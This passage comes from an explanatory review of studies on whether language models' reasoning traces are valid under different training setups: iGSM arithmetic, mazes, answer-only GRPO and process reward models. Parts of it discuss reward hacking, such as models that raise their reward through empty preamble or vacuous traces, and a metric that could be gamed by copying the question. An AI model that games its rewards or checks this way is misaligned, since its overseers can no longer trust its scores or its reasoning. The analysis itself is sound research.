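- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs each salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The reference trace has five steps, each with one operation:

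1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The walruses are a distraction. After parsing a trace, the program makes four checks:

1. Earlier steps define every quantity that a step uses.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
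3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

These checks ignore how a step combines its inputs. One problem asks for the total number of bones in an enclosure with 2 geckos, 7 crocodiles and 1 lizard. In the problem, each gecko has 6 bones, each crocodile has none and each lizard has 8, so the total is 20. The model swapped the bone counts for crocodiles and lizards and got 68, or 22 modulo 23. The step uses the right six quantities and its arithmetic is right, so the trace passes even though its answer is wrong. The program also accepts steps that the question doesn't need, such as working out the number of walruses.

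Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems with up to 23. These are the results for the model trained on clean traces, meaning valid ones with no unnecessary steps:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answer and valid trace | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
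| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces, for these reasons:

| Problem with the trace | Cases |
|---|---|
| It did not parse | 352 |
| It used a quantity in the wrong order, or defined or referred to one wrongly | 14 |
| A step used the wrong inputs but got the right value | 234 |
| A step got a wrong value, which the trace later multiplied by zero | 119 |
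| A wrong value reached the answer, which came out right anyway | 20 |
| Other | 11 |

None of these traces failed the arithmetic check, so a program that checked only the arithmetic would have missed every faulty step it could parse.

The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% shows that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder, but the size of the rise partly reflects the task. Every quantity is a whole number from 0 to 22, and about 15% of the answers are 0, so a wrong input is unusually likely to have the right value anyway or to be multiplied by zero. Some parsing failures are also trivial, such as a trace that failed because it named a quantity with a lowercase letter and then used a capital for it.

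The model was also weaker than the original iGSM models. Ye and colleagues reported valid solutions to 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, compared with 39.7% here. Even if their model had answered all the other problems correctly through invalid traces, only 23.2% of its correct answers would have had invalid traces. The 31.6% is therefore specific to this model and not a fixed property of iGSM.

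### Swapped and scrambled word problems

Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on two kinds of corrupted trace. Swapped traces came from unrelated problems, chosen either at random or to match the number of operations in the correct trace. For shuffled traces, they took a percentage of the sentences from the beginning of the correct trace and put all the tokens from those sentences in random order, leaving the rest readable. They trained another model on answers alone.

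| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 90.7% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
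| None | 87.6% | 58.2% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 36.6% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Swapped, same number of operations | 81.4% | 44.3% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 17.1% |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, so the swapped and no-trace models had almost no useful ability on problems with 20 operations. Their averages for up to 15 operations are high because the test set has many short problems, and both models got nearly everything right on problems with one to four operations.

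Two of the swapped model's published outputs show how little its traces relate to the questions. One problem is about a shark's bones and the other about the animals in a newt enclosure. For both, the model wrote nearly the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the right answer.

No trace from the swapped or shuffled models passed the checks. Swapped traces are readable but unrelated to the problem, while shuffled traces are unreadable at the start but still contain the right names and numbers for the problem. In one example, the first readable step takes the correct value, 13, from the scrambled block. The success of light shuffling therefore shows that a trace can help without being valid, but not that its content is irrelevant.

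The percentages in the table are approximate because sentences vary in length and the shuffled part always ends at a sentence boundary. On average, the "10%" setting shuffles 21% of the tokens and the "50%" setting shuffles 45%.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%, but lowered it from 87.6% to 81.7% on iGSM problems like those in training. The iGSM drop is probably real, since it reaches about 20 points at 10 operations and a second run of the swapped model averaged 79.9%. However, the paper gives only one run of the no-trace model.

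The maze study's no-trace baseline is suspiciously weak. Its model had 500,000 mazes to learn from, while each iGSM model saw about 51 million freshly generated problems. Lehnert and colleagues had already found that models trained only on plans do especially badly with little data. Stechly and colleagues provide a check on this in an appendix, where they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A\* traces in ordinary language:

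| Test mazes | No trace | Right traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Scattered | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Compared with fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on plans alone, adding swapped traces gave no benefit on four of the five kinds of maze and a negligible one on the fifth. On depth-first mazes, where there was plenty of room for improvement, only the right traces helped. This looks much more like the iGSM results than the small-model maze results, though the comparison is only suggestive because, as the researchers acknowledge, Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes in its original training. They describe their results as largely consistent with the small-model ones because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning.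 That is a poor comparison, since the latter was never fine-tuned on the task or its answer format.

A weak baseline doesn't explain why swapped traces helped the small models so much, but extra computation might. The model processes the maze again at every token it writes, even if the text is about something else. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens worked almost as well as a trace on a task that splits into parallel parts, but did not replace step-by-step working. This could fit both studies, because a program can search a maze from many places at once, for instance by blocking all the dead ends together, while many iGSM quantities depend on earlier ones. In iGSM, matching the number of operations made little difference, so longer irrelevant traces did not seem to provide useful computation.

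The benefit could also come from training on the trace rather than from writing it. An A\* log adds hundreds or thousands of tokens to each example, and even a log from the wrong maze shows which cells are neighbours and how distances grow. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a maze model on meaningless filler of the same length, or on the same fixed log for every maze, but neither study includes this control. If filler worked as well as swapped logs, extra computation would be the better explanation.

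The intact ending probably explains much of the accuracy with shuffled iGSM traces. On a problem with 15 operations, shuffling the first 30% of the sentences hides at most about five steps, and the remaining steps are written out normally. The no-trace model answers 98.2% of five-operation problems correctly, so a model of this size can do about five steps without readable working. Shuffling half the sentences hides up to about eight steps, and accuracy drops from 74.9% to 42.9%. The study lacks two experiments that would help test this explanation. Deleting the early sentences instead of shuffling them would show whether the scrambled numbers help, and shuffling the end of the trace would test how much accuracy depends on the readable part.

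Swapped traces beat valid ones by more than 30 points on caves and scattered mazes, and this may be because models trained on swapped traces finish more often. A model trained on valid traces has to write a trace for the new maze, and if the trace breaks down, the plan usually fails too. A model trained on swapped traces can write a familiar kind of trace whatever the maze looks like. Stechly and colleagues report that many outputs ran to the 32,000-token limit without a valid solution. For the model trained on scattered mazes with valid traces, about 31% of traces failed to parse, against 4.5% for its swapped counterpart. Comparing only the outputs that reached a plan would test this explanation, but those figures aren't available.

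Puduppully and colleagues offer a further explanation based on task structure. The unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, whereas harder iGSM problems need more sequential operations. A model may cope with a new layout without useful written steps, but a longer calculation eventually exceeds what it can do before writing anything down. Qwen3-8B's results on depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, are consistent with this explanation. The results for the small Wilson-trained models fit less well, because the model trained on swapped traces scored 52.6% on those mazes, only slightly below the 54.0% for the model trained on correct traces.

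The most useful missing test would be to give a maze model trained on swapped logs the longer problems from the length experiment. If it did worse than a model trained on correct logs, the maze and iGSM results would agree. If it did as well, task structure would need a different explanation.

### Wrong traces for pretrained models

Developers usually start with a pretrained model, which can already do the task to some extent. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned such models on questions about supplied text. Kambhampati also co-wrote the maze and iGSM studies.

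In one question, a man worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966, and the model has to name his other employer at the time. The correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during", then quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace has the wrong relation and an irrelevant fact, but the training example still ends with the right answer. The study used the data sets CoTemp QA for questions about time, MARCO for questions from a search engine, and bAbI for simple reasoning.

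| Data set and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

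Correct traces beat incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, including the one with the largest model. One of the three exceptions, Qwen on bAbI, is a difference of only three questions out of 376. The results support Bhambri and colleagues' claim that correct traces don't reliably lead to better answers. But in most cases, training on correct traces also didn't beat training without traces. Because traces rarely helped, the experiment reveals little about which property makes them helpful.

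The incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. On MARCO, models trained on incorrect traces quoted the right passage more often than models trained on correct ones, 52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen and 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama. On bAbI, models trained on incorrect traces never quoted the right facts, so that data set gives the cleaner comparison. Incorrect traces made no real difference to Qwen's score on bAbI and lowered Llama's by about eight points.

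Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, keeping only those with right answers. These gave the best accuracy on CoTemp QA for every model except Qwen3-8B, while the short, rule-based correct traces gave the worst. In a study with 100 participants, readers found the R1 traces hardest to follow and the rule-based ones easiest. A short valid trace may leave out things that a longer one provides, such as comparisons between several candidate facts, so these results don't isolate the effect of validity.

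Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a pretrained model on longer traces that include reflection, backtracking and self-checking. They found that the structure of the traces was critical, while the content of individual steps had minimal impact. Training on incorrect samples, or removing words associated with reasoning, changed performance little. This makes sense if the pretrained model can already carry out most of the steps and mostly learns when to check its work or try something else. The result doesn't show that a model without that ability could acquire it from wrong steps.

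Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), a separate group at the University of Michigan, found a much larger effect from corruption in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K solutions. They introduced six kinds of error, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step, and carried each error through the later calculations. As the corrupted share of the training data rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

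That average covers three cases: wrong traces with wrong answers, wrong traces with right answers, and right traces with wrong answers. Wrong traces with right answers did the least damage, and right traces with wrong answers did the most. So much of the 30-point fall comes from teaching the model wrong answers, rather than from invalid traces alone. The experiment also differs from the swapped-trace studies, because a corrupted GSM8K solution is still about the right problem and keeps most of its original text.

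The damage disappeared when Misra and colleagues continued training with GRPO. The average returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, within half a point of the model that had started from correct solutions. GRPO without any prior fine-tuning reached only 35.0%, but fine-tuning first on eight three-line traces, each containing a false addition, raised the result to 69.3%. They conclude that the initial traces teach the model a form, and that reinforcement learning then finds reasoning that works. The scoring may exaggerate this effect because it accepts answers only in an exact format, which a model can learn even from traces with false sums. The evidence also comes from one small model on grade-school problems, where a model can reach right answers by chance often enough for GRPO to reward them.

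## Does rewarding only the final answer make the steps more valid?

Most experiments in the previous section trained models on traces supplied to them. In answer-only GRPO, the model writes its own traces, and the reward depends only on the final answer. The steps could still improve, because valid steps tend to lead to right answers more often than invalid ones. One study found that steps did improve in competition mathematics. In mazes, the same kind of training left validity steady in one model and roughly halved it in another.

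### Counting only right answers with valid traces

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a puzzle about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of *K* sampled answers is right. Answer-only training raises Pass@1, but when *K* is large the original model often matches or overtakes the trained one. Some researchers conclude that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already write.

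Wen and colleagues blame the measure, because Pass@K gives full credit to a lucky answer. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if the answer is right and the trace is logically accurate and complete. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, their term for the trace.) If *D* of *G* sampled traces meet both conditions, then

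$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *K* traces picked at random from the *G* include none of the *D*. Pass@K has the same formula with *C*, the number of right answers, in place of *D*. If 4 of 10 traces have right answers but only one of those is valid, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

Wen and colleagues also report *D*/*C*, the share of right answers that have valid traces. This share can fall while CoT-Pass@K rises. Suppose training raises the number of right answers in every 10 from 4 to 8, and the number of right answers with valid traces from 3 to 4. CoT-Pass@1 rises from 30% to 40%, but *D*/*C* falls from 75% to 50%.

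### Why GRPO should favour valid traces

Wen and colleagues prove a theorem about GRPO from two assumptions. The first is that valid traces reach the right answer with a higher probability, *α*, than invalid ones, which do so with probability *β*. The second is that each group of traces is large and contains both right and wrong answers. If *p* is the share of traces that are valid, the argument runs as follows:

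1. The average reward in the group is *μ* = *pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*.
2. Valid traces earn *α* on average. GRPO subtracts *μ* and divides by the standard deviation *σ*, so their average advantage is (*α* − *μ*)/*σ*, which equals (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*.
3. Invalid traces earn *β* on average, so their average advantage is −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*.
4. Since *α* is greater than *β*, the first advantage is positive and the second negative. On average, GRPO therefore makes valid traces more likely and invalid ones less likely.

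Take 100 traces for one problem, with *p* = 0.4, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.3:

| | Right answer (advantage +0.92) | Wrong answer (advantage −1.08) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 36 | 4 | +0.72 |
| Invalid trace | 18 | 42 | −0.48 |

The averages match the theorem's prediction, but the 18 invalid traces with right answers get the same advantage as the 36 valid ones. If training multiplies the probability of every right-answer trace by the same factor until no wrong answers remain, valid traces rise from 40% of the total to 67%. But *D*/*C*, the share of right answers with valid traces, was also 67% before training, so a third of the right answers still come with invalid traces. By then *β* has risen to 1, and GRPO has no training signal left.

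So the theorem does not imply that *D*/*C* will rise. Wen and colleagues expect *β* to fall as training weakens spurious routes to the answer, but their proof doesn't establish this. A rise in *D*/*C* needs a further cause. A plausible one is that the model trains on thousands of problems at once, and valid methods carry over to other problems better than lucky ones. Wen and colleagues also accept that their first assumption can fail, in which case GRPO may reinforce invalid traces.

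### Evidence from competition mathematics

To test this, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, an open recipe based on GRPO. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the original model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for every *K* up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the original model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

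One of the original model's lucky answers was to a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model correctly wrote that the diagonals of a rhombus bisect each other at right angles, but then wrongly concluded that the rhombus must be a square. The calculation that followed still gave the right answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and measured *D*/*C* throughout. It rose from the start of training and kept rising, on both easy and hard training problems. This is the more useful result, because the theorem alone doesn't predict it. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

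All these results depend on one 8-billion-parameter model judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It checked each trace three times, and the AIME gap remained when a trace had to pass all three checks. Repeated checks reduce random errors, but they don't help if the judge consistently misses a certain kind of mistake. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on difficult problems, focusing on flawed solutions by the original model. They do not report how often it wrongly accepts the trained model's solutions, and weak judges tend to accept arguments that are too hard for them to check.

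The judge is also instructed to count missing steps as errors, so part of the gap may come from the trained model skipping fewer steps rather than making fewer false statements.

### Evidence from mazes

Stechly and colleagues applied GRPO to the maze models from the previous section, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each model had originally trained on and 16 traces per maze, and checked the results with their validator. These are the results for the models that had learned from the right logs:

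| Model and test mazes | Correct plans, before | After | Of these, valid traces, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered-trained, scattered | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Scattered-trained, drunkard | 62.1% | 91.2% | 85.2% | 45.7% |
| Scattered-trained, Wilson | 40.8% | 63.7% | 89.0% | 52.1% |
| Scattered-trained, Kruskal | 44.6% | 68.8% | 93.0% | 49.9% |
| Scattered-trained, depth-first | 19.9% | 27.9% | 85.4% | 50.5% |
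| Wilson-trained, Wilson | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson-trained, Kruskal | 83.1% | 91.7% | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| Wilson-trained, depth-first | 54.0% | 62.4% | 87.4% | 92.9% |

The Wilson-trained model's validity held steady. Its apparent gains are doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives slightly higher starting figures for the same model, including 92.0% on depth-first mazes.

The scattered-trained model's validity fell on every kind of maze. New successes with invalid traces don't fully explain this, because the share of all scattered mazes solved with a valid trace also ended lower. This share, CoT-Pass@1, is the product of the columns. It rose from 45.6% before GRPO to 53.8% halfway through, then fell to 38.7% at the end. The later training made the model less likely to find a plan through a legal search, even though it found plans more often overall.

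The most common error also changed. Across all five kinds of maze, the share of traces that failed to parse fell from 31% to 22%, while the share whose first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. Leaving out a "create" line can trigger this second error, so some of the drop in validity may come from incomplete records rather than illegal search, but the published counts do not separate the two.

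Stechly and colleagues report one GRPO run per model, and validity seems to vary between runs. Before GRPO, two copies of the model trained on scattered mazes have listed validities of 81.1% and 58.9% on those mazes. The lower figure may be a share of all mazes rather than of correct plans, in which case the comparable number is about 91%. The 38-point fall is larger than the gap between the copies on either reading, and it occurred in stages on all five kinds of maze, so it is unlikely to be noise.

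GRPO also improved the models trained on swapped logs. Correct plans rose from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on Wilson mazes and from 89.1% to 98.5% for the one trained on scattered mazes, each tested on its own kind of maze. None of their traces were valid before or after GRPO. It can only reinforce traces that a model already writes, so there were no valid traces for it to reinforce.

### Did the theorem's assumption hold in the mazes?

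The decline looks like a case in which valid traces were no more successful than invalid ones. But combining the figures above with the paper's counts of error-free traces suggests otherwise. For the scattered-trained model, over all 5,000 test mazes:

| Stage of GRPO | Valid traces (*p*) | Valid traces with a correct plan (*α*) | Invalid traces with a correct plan (*β*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 97% | 10% |
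| Halfway | 42% | 99% | 34% |
| End | 33% | 99% | 53% |

The share of valid traces fell in the second half of training, even though *α* was far above *β* at every stage. Wen and colleagues' argument implies that the share should have risen.

One possible reason is that these figures mix easy and hard mazes, while GRPO compares traces for the same maze. Suppose a model solves every easy maze whatever trace it writes, fails every hard one, and writes valid traces mostly on easy ones. Valid traces would then succeed much more often overall, but on any single maze valid and invalid traces would succeed equally often, so GRPO would not favour the valid ones.

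The last step of the theorem also assumes that each trace's probability responds separately to its own advantage. Under that assumption, a positive average advantage for valid traces makes them more common. But in a neural network, an update for one trace also changes the probability of many others. If invalid traces share a simple shortcut that works on most mazes, such as skipping part of the search, training may spread that shortcut faster than it spreads legal search.

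The theorem also covers only the training problems, and these are test mazes. This probably isn't the main explanation, since validity fell just as steeply on new mazes of the same kind as the training mazes.

### Fewer visible errors in grade-school mathematics

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) judge mathematical reasoning by coherence, a weaker standard than validity. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and had GPT-4o translate each trace into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. GPT-4o then checked for four kinds of error: a false premise, a false rule, an arithmetic mistake and a badly formatted answer. A trace is coherent if it has none of these. Skipping a necessary calculation counts as a false rule, so "Alice paid $54,000, so each acorn cost $15" fails because it omits the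 division by 3,600 acorns.

A valid trace must be coherent, but Samineni and colleagues don't take coherence as proof of validity, because checking for a few types of local error doesn't show that the whole argument works. They also didn't test the logical translations with a proof checker such as Lean.

On problems that both the original and the trained model answered correctly, coherence rose to as much as 96%. On problems that only the trained model got right, its coherence was about 85%, compared with 0% for the original model. The second comparison means little because Samineni and colleagues count a trace as coherent only if its answer is right, so the original model had to score zero.

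GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. It classified only 57.8% of the human-labelled responses correctly, and always answering "no error" would have scored 50%, because half of the responses contained no error. It was instructed not to flag an error when in doubt. The study is therefore weak evidence that training removed some visible mistakes from traces with right answers, and it can't support a claim about validity.

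Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied the internal activity of a different model, OLMo-2-1B, as it trained on GSM8K with answer rewards. They inserted reasoning mistakes into problems and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the mistakes from that activity. The probes did about equally well at all 13 points in training, with AUROC between 0.798 and 0.840. If the steps did improve, this suggests that the model began producing its better traces more often without becoming better at representing mistakes.

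### When the trace stops mattering

Answer-only training can also produce traces that are too empty to be right or wrong. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use two measures to detect this. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace short at each token and makes the model answer from there. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of the model's original answer after *k* of the *T* tokens, then

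$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the answer's probability is 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is 0 because the trace made no difference. If the probability stays at 0.1 for nine-tenths of the trace and then jumps to 0.9, CIR is about 0.48 bits.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer by following the trace with the answer deleted. GPT-4o-mini does this once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise.

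Neither measure tests validity. Suppose the trace for Ana's pens is "3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 2 = 14" and the model answers 14. With the 14 deleted, GPT-4o-mini could still complete the sum both times, so SR would be 1 even though the trace is invalid. A valid trace would have a CIR near 0 if the model could do the sum without the trace.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can score. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On matrix puzzles, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans. In an extreme case, Llama3.2-3B's trace for a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up as "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the format.

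They then trained the same Qwen model to answer without any trace. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, accuracy was 5 points lower on average with a trace than without one. On the other tasks, writing a trace raised accuracy by 18 points. So training seems not to improve the trace on tasks that the model can learn without one. On the hardest MATH problems, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

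Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model, before GRPO, on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. They tried this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, with these approximate results after GRPO:

| Traces from o3-mini | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without these traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The traces came from a stronger model, so the small model may have learned from them how to do the tasks as well as how to write out its reasoning.

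The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. SR's only safeguard is deleting the answer, so a model could raise its score by copying the question into the trace. SR still improved when the researchers removed paraphrases of the question.

### What decides the direction?

The maze models trained on a mixture of right and swapped logs give the clearest evidence. Stechly and colleagues applied GRPO to these as well, with the following results on Wilson mazes. The last two columns combine the published figures:

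| Logs swapped in earlier training | Of correct plans, valid traces, before | After | Solved with a valid trace, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 84.9% | 91.9% | 54.9% | 75.8% |
| Half | 81.2% | 73.6% | 50.2% | 64.7% |
| Three quarters | 30.3% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 12.0% |

With the same reward and the same kind of maze, validity rose in one model and fell in another, depending on the traces in their earlier training. Whether the half-swapped model improved also depends on the measure. After GRPO, it solved more mazes with valid traces, which is an improvement by CoT-Pass@1, but a smaller share of its correct plans had valid traces.

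The share of valid traces a model starts with only partly explains how far that share falls. The half-swapped and scattered-trained models both began with about 81% valid traces, but the scattered-trained model's share fell much further. The difference may depend on how accurate a model can be with invalid traces. On scattered mazes, the model trained on swapped logs was far more accurate before GRPO than the one trained on the right logs, so a model could gain a lot of accuracy there by abandoning legal search.

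This also fits the results in mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter model can already write some valid solutions to AIME problems, and a wrong method seldom gives the right answer out of a thousand possible ones. *α* is therefore likely to be well above *β* on each problem, as the theorem requires. But this can fail for a weaker model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that correct steps may not lead to right answers often enough if the model usually gets the rest of the solution wrong. The reward then does little to encourage those steps, and training can settle on worse ones.

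The effect of rewarding only the final answer can vary even between problems in one training run. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind right answers. The reasoning improved substantially early in training on problems that the model could learn, but its quality stayed low on many that the paper classes as unlearnable. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses right answers with poor reasoning by using step scores to filter the traces that GRPO learns from.

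The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the maze validator is much stricter than a model judge. Wen and colleagues' results support the claim that answer rewards can improve reasoning, as scored by a model judge, for one strong base model on hard problems. The maze results show with more certainty that accuracy can rise while validity falls, but only in small models on a task they can do without valid traces. Running GRPO on the iGSM word problems would help connect the two sets of results, because a program can check those traces and the longer problems seem to require written steps.

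## What changes when the steps themselves are rewarded?

If answer-only rewards leave invalid steps in place, the obvious remedy is to reward the steps as well. This requires a more reliable grader than choosing among finished solutions does, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including text the grader scores highly by mistake. In published experiments, step rewards often speed up training or improve answers. The evidence that they improve the steps is weaker, and one study suggests the opposite.

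### Adding up step scores

The usual way to credit a step in reinforcement learning is to add up the rewards from that step to the end of the trace:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of step *i*, *n* is the number of steps, and *γ* is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. The process version of GRPO adds up its normalized scores this way, with *γ* = 1.

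A solution is no better for having more correct lines, so adding up the step scores makes less sense here than in a game where every point is worth having. In the egg problem, suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to the correct product, 0.8 to the correct subtraction, and 0.95 to an empty remark such as "Let's read the question carefully", which is hard to fault. Adding the scores would reward the remark more than either calculation.

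| Trace | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two-step solution | 1.70 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Six empty remarks, then the solution | 7.40 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Six empty remarks and no solution | 5.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores more than quadruples the reward for a padded solution, while taking the minimum leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the scores penalizes padding but also necessary steps. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, warn that the product pushes a model towards fewer steps. They take the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores and multiply it by a factor that depends on the number of steps. The root alone would reward padding here, raising the score from 0.85 to 0.92 when the model adds the empty remarks.

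The last row shows a failure that taking the minimum doesn't fix. A trace that never attempts the problem contains no risky step, so it has the highest minimum of the three.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, train with a soft version of the minimum. They transform each score before adding:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

Jia and colleagues use the same kind of weighting to combine error probabilities. When the temperature *T* is small, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step. That step and those before it then each receive roughly the minimum score as credit, and the steps after it receive roughly zero.

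They illustrate the difference with a trace from training, in which the model has to rotate a complex number. The trace has three steps of preamble and six of solution, some of them wrong. The PRM scores below follow from the published credits, which use *T* = 1 and leave out the baseline:

| Step | PRM score | Credit, sum | Credit, soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preamble) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
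| 2 (preamble) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (preamble) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards makes the preamble more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, so the model can increase its reward by discussing problems without solving them. Taking the soft minimum instead makes every step of this failed attempt less likely, especially the first wrong step.

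### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

The developers of R1 tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's development, summarizes their reasons. General reasoning does not divide neatly into small steps, and a grader cannot easily tell whether each step is right. A learned step reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the model raises its reward without doing the task better. Countering this requires retraining the PRM, which complicates training.

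*DeepSeek-R1* adds that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can check the result, the developers used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of training steps.

Earlier sections covered the difficulties of defining and judging steps. The claim about reward hacking is stronger, because it implies that even a good PRM would eventually fail as a training reward.

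### A good PRM that failed as a reward

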